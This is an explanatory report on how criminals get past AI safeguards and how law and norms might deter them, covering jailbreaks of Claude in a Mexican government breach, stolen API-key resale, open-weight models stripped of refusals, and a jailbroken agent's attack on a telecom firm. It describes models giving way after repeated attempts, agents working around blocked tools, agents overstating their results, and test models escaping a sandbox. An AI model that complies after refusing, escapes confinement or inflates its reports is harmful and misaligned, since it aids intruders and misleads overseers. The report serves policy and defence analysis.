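# Criminal circumvention of AI safeguards, and what law and norms can do to deter it

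## What AI safeguards are, who gets round them, and the legal ideas needed

AI developers use safeguards, which are any measures that keep a model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, check who holds an account, and monitor use. Circumvention means getting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbreak is circumvention through what a user sends to the model, without changing the model itself. Some people circumvent safeguards to find and report weaknesses, and others do it to steal.

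One such theft was reported in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026) described findings by the Israeli firm Gambit Security that an unknown user had broken into Mexican government agencies over several weeks with the help of Claude, the chatbot of the US company Anthropic. Claude refused at first, but the user kept trying until it complied. Gambit counted 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak and banned the accounts, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both said they had found no breach. Gambit also had a commercial interest in the research, which it released together with news of $61 million in funding, as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) noted.

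### The layers of safeguards and who controls them

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers layer several, a practice engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, sorts the layers by when they act: during training, when a developer puts the model into a product, and after release. It adds a last layer outside the technology, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

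Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, though sorting such large data sets is costly and prone to error. People then rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they rated well. Developers also attack their own models and train them to refuse those attacks. They can only train against an attack once they have an example of it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a game of cat and mouse.

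The provider places separate programs around the trained model to screen requests and answers. If the model is an agent, which takes actions on a computer as well as writing replies, the provider can also run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should prevent it from affecting anything outside. Monitoring continues after release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a mix of automated systems and human review. It also reports that, before Anthropic launched a tool with which Claude operates a computer, staff found in testing that the tool could help spammers, so they added the option of disabling it for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

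Skilled attackers can still get past AI safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that they succeeded about half the time when given ten tries, based on figures that developers had reported for models released up to mid-2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that one took about 40 times as much expert effort to bypass as the other. That test covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute found large differences between providers and between types of request. By December 2025, every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This evidence suggests that safeguards can greatly increase the time and effort needed to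 circumvent them, but that a patient expert will usually succeed.

Who controls the safeguard layers depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it through an account, so the provider keeps the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

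| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The developer, until someone retrains a copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider; a business that builds on the model can add its own | Whoever runs the copy, who may leave them out |
| Account checks | The provider and any business in between | Nobody, for a copy on a private computer |
| Monitoring | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
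| Repair or withdrawal | The provider, for all users at once | Nobody can recall copies; download sites can remove their own |

Many people use Claude through another company's product and never deal with Anthropic, so what that company does matters. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises such companies to consider making customers sign up for an account, and to warn or suspend those who repeatedly break the rules. They can also choose to send Anthropic a scrambled identifier for each user, which lets Anthropic trace violations more precisely.

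### How a capable system ends up without working safeguards

People who misuse a hosted model leave its safeguards in place and get round them with a jailbreak or through someone else's account. The provider can still keep records of the conversation, close the account and train its next model on what happened.

Alteration is different because the person works on a copy of the weights and can remove the safeguards permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as much easier than defeating a closed model's safeguards, but adds that many users will lack either the skill or a reason to try. Those who do try get a system not far behind the best, since the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A thief could also steal a developer's weights and obtain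 the most capable models, though nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft as of December 2025.

Someone could also build a new system without safeguards. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate, which rules out nearly everyone except states and large companies. A system good enough for fraud may cost far less, but a criminal who can download a model for free has little reason to build one.

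Developers also switch safeguards off themselves, to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models escaped their sandbox during such tests in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products have.

A capable model without working safeguards is an unconstrained system, whether someone removed the safeguards or never added them. For an investigator, the ways of obtaining one differ mainly in the evidence they leave. Use of a hosted model can leave records that a court can order the company to produce, while an altered copy on a private computer may leave none.

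### Who does it, and how far the law can reach them

Criminals who want money or something they can sell weigh gains against risks, so punishment can in principle deter them if the police can find them. The security firm Straiker claims that one such group, CyberCartel, used Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok in attacks on more than 400 Latin American banks, according to Tribuna's *Una red vinculada a México usó Claude y Grok en ciberataques* (2026). AI also seems to have increased the number of people who can commit such crimes. Amazon discovered that a low-skilled hacker had breached some 600 firewalls with commercially available AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers*. The same newspaper had earlier described the culprits as a small group, which shows how little outsiders often know about an attacker.

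Ideological attackers want to damage an opponent or draw attention to a cause. Fines and seized bank accounts matter less to them, and some may welcome a trial. Courts can still imprison them, which stops the individual whether or not it deters others.

Hobbyists act from curiosity or to impress their peers. They often do little to hide and have jobs to lose, so the law reaches them easily, sometimes more easily than their conduct deserves. It can be hard to tell them from thieves by their actions alone. The Los Angeles Times mentions someone who used Claude to take control of thousands of robot vacuum cleaners and could watch live video from strangers' homes. The article gives no motive, and the same access could have served a prank or a burglary.

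Security researchers break safeguards to report the weakness, and developers pay some of them for it. They publish under their own names, which makes them the easiest people on this list to sue or charge. Those defending against an attack also have a legitimate reason to want a model that refuses less. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack, commercial models refused to examine the attacker's commands, as Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* pointed out.

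Courts can easily reach companies, which have registered addresses, assets and regulators, but it is hard to prove what their managers knew. When a state is behind an attack, investigators may be fairly sure who was responsible and still be unable to arrest anyone, because a government that sponsors hackers will not extradite them. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic blamed suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers for using Claude against about 30 targets worldwide.

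An intruder's motive may stay unknown for months, or permanently. Claims Journal reported that the intruder in the Mexican case sought the identities of government employees, but Gambit could not tell what the intruder had done with them and did not name a group.

### The legal ideas

Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a mental element, which is the state of mind specified by the offence. A guest who leaves a party in someone else's coat, believing it to be her own, is not a thief, and neither is a guest who only thinks about taking it. For hacking, the act is usually unauthorised access, meaning entry to all or part of a computer without permission. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to US criminal law, someone who commits a crime with a chatbot's help is as guilty as someone who had a human helper.

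Lawyers rank mental elements from intent down to negligence. A dog owner whose dog bites the postman acted with intent if she set the dog on him. She acted with knowledge if she opened the gate for another reason, practically certain that the dog would attack. She was reckless if she consciously took an unjustified risk, such as walking the dog without a muzzle after many warnings. She was negligent if she failed to notice a risk that a careful owner would have noticed.

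In a real case much like this one, Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building, and after about 30 incidents and repeated warnings the dogs killed a neighbour. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and other charges. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge because he thought murder required her to have known that death was highly probable. The California Supreme Court held that it was enough for her to be aware that she was endangering another person's life. Just Security applies the same reasoning to AI. A developer that knows in a general way that people might misuse its model runs little risk of prosecution, but the risk might be a good deal higher for one that has repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and chooses not to add a widely recognised safeguard.

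However, there have been few successful prosecutions of manufacturers. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company testing the car.

Criminal liability means that the state prosecutes and can imprison or fine the offender. In a civil case an injured party sues, usually for money or a court order, and needs less proof. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Negligence is seldom enough for a criminal conviction, but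 the airline had to pay even though no one had committed a crime.

Liability can also extend beyond the person who commits the crime. A burglar who enters a house bears primary liability, and a friend who helped plan the break-in bears secondary liability. US law generally requires that the helper meant the crime to succeed, so the hardware shop that sold the crowbar is not liable just because it knew that some of its customers are burglars. For AI companies, this distinction between intent and knowledge may be the most important one in criminal law.

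Just Security illustrates the line with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements to pass moderation and coached the advertisers. Three executives were convicted at trial and two more pleaded guilty, on a charge that required much the same intent as secondary liability does. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. They never said why, so the contrast between the cases is an inference by lawyers, and no court has ruled on it. It is consistent with an August 2025 statement by a senior US Justice Department official, speaking about digital assets, that developers of neutral tools should generally not answer for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. By that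 reasoning, someone who strips a model of its safeguards and markets it to fraudsters is at greater legal risk than the provider of a general-purpose model.

Jurisdiction determines which country's courts and police may act. A swindler who posts forged invoices to a pensioner abroad may have broken the law in both countries, but the pensioner's police need the swindler's country to arrest him. Sometimes that country cooperates, as when Canadian authorities arrested Alexander Moucka in Ontario on a US warrant over data thefts from more than 160 companies (Krebs, *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions*, 2024). Suspects can also be arrested when they travel. Police in Montenegro, working with the FBI, arrested an Iranian-Turkish citizen whom a New York court wanted on hacking charges (Vanguardia, *La policía de Montenegro y el FBI arrestan a un iraní*, 2026). The US warrant would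 probably have been useless if he had stayed in Iran. In the Mexican case, the reported victims were in Mexico, the model's provider was in the United States, the firm that found the evidence was Israeli, and no one has said where the intruder was.

### Norms

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people uphold through conscience, reputation or exclusion, with or without a law behind it. For example, no statute forbids pushing into the queue at a bakery, yet most people wait their turn, and those who push in get disapproving looks or lose their place. A law comes from a legislature or a court. Officials enforce it within their own borders, using penalties fixed in advance, against people proven to have broken it. A norm needs no prosecutor and can reach across borders to wherever the group has members, but it binds only people who care what the group thinks of them.

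In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated documents setting out how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most such commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks its own mainly risks embarrassment and lost business. Someone who has stolen a model's weights would not face that pressure, because they have no reputation as a developer to protect. Norms can also become law, and a few governments have begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties.

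## Misuse of hosted models and the trade in stolen access

Anyone who misuses a hosted model has to go through its provider, using either their own account or someone else's. Their own is often enough, because providers sell access to the public and a fraudster looks like any other new customer until the requests start. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the propagandists behind them switched between accounts and hid their locations. Using someone else's account has advantages, though, and a criminal market now supplies such accounts.

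### How offenders steal access and sell it on

Businesses usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret string of characters that their software sends with every request so the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. According to Anthropic, most of the stolen access that reaches the market comes from customers who accidentally published their keys in code, phone apps or websites, which thieves search constantly. Other customers lose their keys in a break-in, or install a fake version of a popular AI program that copies the passwords on their machine.

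Thieves sell the keys to brokers, who often supply resellers advertising cheap access to leading models. Resellers keep a stock of stolen keys and replace each one when its allowance runs out. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model without telling them. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. It can therefore be hard to tell offenders from victims in this trade.

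A thief can sell a stolen API key without ever using it. If he does use it, someone else pays for the computing, and the provider's records attribute the use to the key's legitimate owner.

Some organisations run models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet without a password, so a thief does not need a key to use them. The security firm Sysdig points out that these servers have no usage limits or billing. No provider monitors them for misuse, either.

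In the summer of 2026, Symantec, another security firm, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most of the senders were looking for models they could reach, trying stolen keys or probing for exposed settings files. One attacker's software sent the decoy its complete instructions, which told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, install cryptocurrency miners, and continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person.

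Symantec's figure counts attempts, and one automated scanner can make thousands of them from many addresses. Some attempts may have come from researchers surveying the internet. The decoy's results are good evidence that strangers will soon find an unprotected AI server, but they don't show how many thieves there are or how often they succeed.

### What they use it for, and what the provider can see

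In the cases Anthropic describes, hackers mostly used the model for work they would otherwise have done themselves or paid others to do. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took AI keys from several victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on stolen keys. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and then published a dark-web site where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

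A third group, which had previously broken into hotel-booking platforms, turned to AI companies after stealing one vendor's keys. It attacked about 30 of these companies in four days, hoping to reach a better model, a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says all the attempts failed.

Providers can learn a great deal from their records, which contain the requests, the model's answers and sometimes the commands that the model ran on a victim's computer. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and knew that one of them was interviewing for a job at a security company. The evidence is weaker when the offender uses a stolen key, because the offender's requests are mixed with the owner's. The French-speaking activist mixed them deliberately. In such a case, the owner's bill may be the first sign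 of misuse.

A provider also sees only part of the offence. It may see someone write propaganda without knowing whether anyone read it, or see someone prepare an attack without learning whether it worked. Anthropic says that it loses sight of an influence campaign once the material is online, and then depends on public reporting and data from other companies.

Bans also work less well against fast crimes. ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen login to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while offenders used stolen keys for weeks. Closing an account after weeks of abuse may protect the next victim, but it doesn't help the earlier ones. Bans work better against propaganda because it is slower. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single account belonging to a French advertising agency and removed it before the sites had attracted much real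 audience, although they had published at least 8,913 articles.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The Mexican breach is unusually well documented because the intruder was careless. According to Claims Journal, Gambit Security was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found publicly exposed material from the attack, including long conversations with Claude. Trend Micro, a larger security firm, also found a server that the intruder had left exposed. Outsiders could therefore read what the intruder asked for and what the model did, which normally only the provider can do.

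According to Gambit's technical report, as described in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Claude sometimes resisted by questioning whether the operations were legitimate, asking for evidence of authorisation or declining to make certain tools. It also refused to help hide the intruder's tracks. Gambit says Claude's safeguards gave way after about 40 minutes, though Claude kept refusing individual requests during the campaign, which Anthropic confirmed.

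Once it complied, Claude looked for weaknesses in the agencies' systems, wrote programs to exploit them and ran commands on government computers. Gambit counted more than 1,000 requests from the intruder and more than 5,000 resulting commands, and estimated that Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote activity. The intruder also asked Claude where else to find government identities, which led Gambit to suspect that some targets were chosen along the way. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes Claude as less independent than the 75% might suggest, because the intruder supervised its work, interrupting and correcting it whenever it went in the wrong direction.

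Claude's initiative is clearest in the attack on Monterrey's water utility, which Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined. Gambit had asked Dragos, a specialist in the security of industrial equipment, for help. The intruder told Claude to survey the utility's office network. Without being told to look for industrial systems, Claude picked out a server that linked the offices to the equipment running the water supply, and judged it an important target. It then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the equipment.

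The role of OpenAI's models is harder to establish. Gambit says the intruder turned to ChatGPT for advice when Claude ran into problems, and used an OpenAI model to turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. OpenAI said it had found attempts by the intruder to break its rules and that its models had refused them. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it recognised as violations. A model that would refuse to break into a tax office might well summarise the files afterwards, since that looks like ordinary office work.

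Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have raised the alarm. Gambit dates the campaign from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved after investigating Gambit's claims. OpenAI also banned the intruder's accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Anthropic added that it uses such cases to train Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, had built-in checks that could disrupt misuse. In April 2026, VPN Central found no statement about the case on either company's website (*AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*). Anthropic's September report covers the same months but doesn't include the breach among its hacking cases.

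Part of the story can be checked without relying on Gambit. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) and Trend Micro's account are both based on files from a server that the intruder controlled. Dragos worked from more than 350 files from Gambit's investigation, so it checked Gambit's reading of the evidence but did not find evidence of its own.

| Claim by Gambit | Support from others |
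|---|---|
| An intruder used Claude to break into government systems | Trend Micro and Oasis Security, from the intruder's files; Anthropic confirmed the misuse |
| Nine government bodies breached | Trend Micro counted six between 27 December and 4 January; some of the bodies deny it |
| 150 gigabytes stolen | Oasis Security gives about the same figure but no method |
| 195 million identities or taxpayer records | Gambit alone |
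| Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity | Gambit alone |
| Claude's safeguards gave way after about 40 minutes | Gambit alone |
| An OpenAI model processed stolen data | Dragos, from Gambit's files |

The break-in and the use of Claude are well supported, but the size of the theft is much less certain. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million records cannot mean 195 million living people. The state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, and the national electoral institute said it had found no breach. Neither is on Oasis Security's list of targets, so their denials need not conflict with the intruder's files. An agency may also deny a theft in good faith because it failed to notice it, and the intruder may have exaggerated in the notes.

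Gambit's chief strategy officer said in a blog post, reported by the Los Angeles Times, that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible. Other evidence suggests that strong security can stop AI-assisted intruders. Trend Micro saw them fail against well-defended organisations because the model could not find a way through, and the intruder in Monterrey got no further than a password prompt. Dragos concluded that the AI tools saved the intruder time and effort but added no new methods of attacking industrial equipment.

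### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic discovered the best-known earlier case in mid-September 2025, when it noticed suspicious activity on Claude. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers behind the campaign, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programmers. Their targets, about 30 in all, included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a few of the break-in attempts succeeded. Anthropic said that people chose the targets while Claude did up to 90% of the hands-on work.

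Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and passed its findings to governments and other companies. It also added programs to detect similar misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

Other experts were divided, as a Live Science headline put it, over the claim that this was the first such attack. The training company AI CERTs mentions researchers who urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Their caution is well founded, because Anthropic did not name the victims and nobody outside the company could read the conversations, whereas Gambit and Trend Micro later could in the Mexican case. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for both the 90% figure and the link to China. The figure is also hard to interpret, because a model can carry out nine tenths of the steps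 in an attack while a person makes every important decision.

Anthropic also stands to gain from such stories, since they advertise how capable its models are. When it published its September 2026 report, a user on X complained of claims "that cannot be verified" and of journalists who repeated them without asking questions (The National, 2026). The complaint is only partly fair, because the report lists internet addresses and websites that the attackers used, which other security teams can look for in their own records. In July, Microsoft had separately described a hotel Wi-Fi attack method that appears in one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage operation. Microsoft's account makes it more likely that the operation took place, but it cannot confirm what Claude contributed.

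### What a count of banned accounts can show

Anthropic says that between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, then studied what their users had done. The users of 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

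This information is useful for understanding how detected offenders behave, but not for estimating how common offenders are. One person can open ten accounts, and someone using a stolen key may not have an account at all. Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and investigations, so any misuse those methods tend to miss will be rare in the figures, however common it really is. A rise next year could mean more crime or better detection. A banned account also does not necessarily mean there was a victim, since some users may have been stopped before they did any harm.

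The individual cases in the September report have a different weakness, which is that Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel, and says that they "aren’t typical misuse". It also says that in hacking cases it found no malicious use of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if offenders had hidden their use successfully. The report's broader claim, that lone individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier, is the judgment of experienced investigators who had no comparison group of hackers working without AI.

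### What providers can do, and where it stops working

Providers can check who their customers are, monitor what they do, ban them and warn others. Each of these measures stops only some offenders.

Identity checks help against people who open accounts in false names, and they give the police someone to look for. But they don't stop criminals from using a stolen key, because the person who passed the check is the victim. Criminals also get round identity checks in other industries. The group that attacked the AI companies had obtained verified accounts on trading and marketplace sites, in some cases by capturing the login of a real person who had just proved their identity. Providers that reserve their most capable models for approved users can expect similar attempts.

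Monitoring identifies offenders by their conduct, so it can work even when the account name is false or the key is stolen. But crime and honest work can look alike. A company testing its own defences asks a model many of the same questions as an intruder does, and much of what the intruder in Mexico wanted from OpenAI's model was ordinary data processing. Intruders also divide their work between models. In the Mexican case, Anthropic and OpenAI each held part of the record, and Gambit could combine the parts only because the intruder had left them exposed.

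Sharing information helps AI companies find misuse. Anthropic says that it passes its findings to authorities and other companies where appropriate, and it also benefits from tips. It discovered a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic because outside investigators looking into the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had alerted it. Customers can help by guarding their API keys as carefully as their passwords and by buying access only from authorised sellers.

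A provider can ban someone quickly, without going to court or knowing the person's name or country. For the same reasons, a ban is a mild punishment. The offender loses an account and perhaps some prepaid credit, but keeps whatever he has stolen and can return under another name or with another key. Microsoft has gone further by suing a group of resellers that it calls Storm-2139, but a lawsuit takes far more time and evidence than closing an account.

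An offender whose account is closed can also switch to another model. The intruder in Mexico was already using two companies' models, and the thieves who broke into the AI vendor stole keys to several. Trend Micro found clear signs of an AI agent in an April 2026 attack on Brazilian financial organisations but could not identify the model, so it had no provider to notify. An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no account to close.

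## Altered open-weight models and systems built without safeguards

Most developers train open-weight models to refuse some dangerous requests. This training remains in a downloaded copy and works as long as the user doesn't alter it.

### Why the holder of the weights controls the safeguards

A model learns to refuse requests during training, and this behavior is stored in the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. A developer that keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards and monitor how people use it. But anyone who has the weights can change them. They also control any filters and monitoring on their copy, and they can keep using it after the developer publishes a safer version.

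Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can also try to remove its safeguards as often as he likes. If he ruins the copy, he can delete it and start again, whereas every attempt on a hosted model gives the provider another chance to notice. Depending on the country, altering a private copy may not break any computer-crime law.

Only one person needs to remove a model's safeguards, because altered copies circulate too. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a break-in at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models on its own servers. In November 2026 an intruder replaced one of those models, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a copy altered to remove its refusals. According to Prime Intellect, the copy came from weights that were already public. It refused almost nothing on safety tests but scored the same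 as the original on two capability tests. This suggests that removing the refusals reduced the model's ability little, though two tests are limited evidence. The customers had not asked for the altered model and had no obvious way to notice it, so users who want safeguards also depend on whoever hosts the model.

If a developer learns a month after releasing a model's weights that the model helps with something worse than anyone expected, it can publish a warning and a better model, but it cannot take back the copies people already have. Developers therefore have to look for the worst a model can do before they release it, including what it can do after someone has altered it.

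### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Altering a model's refusals does not make it more capable, so the danger depends largely on how capable open-weight models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time since the best closed models reached the current level of the best open ones.

Using an index that combines the results of many tests, the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber tasks and estimated a lag of four to seven months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

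| What the researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| General capability, earlier estimate (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| Cyber tasks, two recent models (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Following furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

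Epoch's figures show no narrowing of the gap in general capabilities, but AISI's show that the gap in cyber capabilities has narrowed. Both estimates may be too small because developers can train for tests whose questions are public. A comparison using private tests found that public tests understated the gap by almost half.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and its US counterpart, found it well below the newest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the testers' requests to write attack code or carry out attacks, as The Decoder reported, so a criminal would not have needed to alter the model.

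Most criminals lose little by using a model a few months behind the newest ones, because it can still write a convincing fake invoice. The lag matters more to someone attacking a well-defended target, who may need abilities that only the newest models have.

Many criminals are probably further behind than the table suggests, because large models are expensive to run even when they are free to download. In August 2026 researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, had not yet recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The hackers preferred DeepSeek's models, which were weaker but cheap, easy to customise and lightly guarded. TeamT5 also said that Western models were in demand but took much more effort to get round. Safeguards on hosted models therefore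 seem to push some offenders towards less capable tools, even though skilled attackers can defeat those safeguards.

If a new closed model can find flaws that earlier models missed, a software company with access to it can find and repair those flaws in its own products before an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI warned that the lag between closed and open-weight models is getting shorter, as The Decoder noted. Four months is long enough to write most repairs, but it may be too short for a hospital that has to schedule downtime to install each one.

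### What it costs to build a model from scratch

Someone who wanted a model that never had safeguards could train one. The cost depends mainly on how many parameters the model has (the numbers that make up its weights) and how many tokens it learns from (fragments of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

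For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours. Renting it would cost about $9 million, assuming a rate of $2 an hour. A thousand such chips would finish in six months.

The estimate is about right, though a little low. Meta reported using 6.4 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model of the same size trained on a similar amount of text. At the same rental rate, that would cost nearly $13 million.

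The sum covers only one successful training run. It excludes failed runs, smaller experiments, engineers' salaries, collecting and cleaning the text, and the further training that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions or operates a computer. A criminal would also have to find someone willing to rent him a thousand chips for six months without asking what they were for. The resulting model would be roughly comparable to a good one from 2024.

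Running an existing model is far cheaper than training one. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on four data-centre chips. At $2 an hour per chip, running all four continuously for two weeks would cost about $2,700, and the $9 million for the training run would cover about 125 years.

The larger sum is far out of reach for a criminal supplier like the one NDTV describes, a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for between $44,500 and $74,000. At those prices, it would have needed between 120 and 200 sales to pay for a single training run.

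A lone fraudster or a small gang can use a downloaded model, altered or not, but cannot realistically build one. The richest ransomware gangs could perhaps afford to, but the result would be worse than what they could download. States can afford to and may have reasons to, such as keeping their operations off foreign technology. Companies already build capable models for ordinary commercial purposes, and a company that neglects safeguards can produce an unconstrained system without any criminal intent. Kimi K3 came close to being unconstrained on cyber tasks. Such a system is therefore more likely to come from a careless company than from criminals building their own.

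### Operation Snowball

In early November 2026, Anna Pham, founder of the malware analysis non-profit Malbear Labs, found an attacker's working folder open to anyone on the internet during a routine search for suspicious servers. Malbear published its findings on 8 November and named the campaign Operation Snowball. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reported that the folder contained more than 70 transcripts and the attacker's AI agent's reports on its own progress.

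The agent used a model called DeepSeek Flash. It spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company, which Malbear did not name, and 13 organisations with systems in the company's data centre. The operator wrote in Chinese and intervened little. He chose the part of the network to attack, put three machines off-limits and sometimes wrote only "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement without being told to. Malbear thought the evidence fitted an operator of Chinese origin but did not connect him to a government.

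The attacker used a jailbreak and did not need an altered model. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, quoted Pham as saying that the agent was not "rogue" and had done exactly what its operator set it up to do. She also thought the agent had achieved more in two weeks than its operator could have without a team.

It is unclear whether the attacker ran the model himself or rented it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that his software "ran on" DeepSeek Flash, which could mean he used a copy on his own machine, DeepSeek's paid service, or one of the many companies that host open models. The jailbreak is weak evidence that he rented it. A customer who cannot change the weights has no other way to stop the refusals, but a jailbreak also works on a private copy and may be easier than altering it.

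Whether the attacker rented the model or ran it himself matters for deterrence. If he rented it, some company had a record of his requests for two weeks and could have cut him off. It may also know how he paid. If he ran it himself, the folder he forgot to protect may have been the only chance to catch him.

The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, some private encryption keys and data from a healthcare organisation's user directory. In its reports, the agent also claimed to have reached subscribers' bills and millions of patient records in a database that still had its factory password. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Malbear had not said in its post whether anyone had checked these claims with the victims, or whether the attacker had got into all 13 organisations. An article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala,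 *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*, added that no third party had verified the scale. An agent's account of its own success deserves particular caution because Anthropic found that Claude had often overstated its results in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

A longer lag between open and closed models would hardly have helped the telecommunications company, because a lag gives defenders only a few months' head start and the company had left some known flaws unfixed for years. The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco software that Cisco had repaired in August, then used two others that had been public knowledge since 2013 and 2020.

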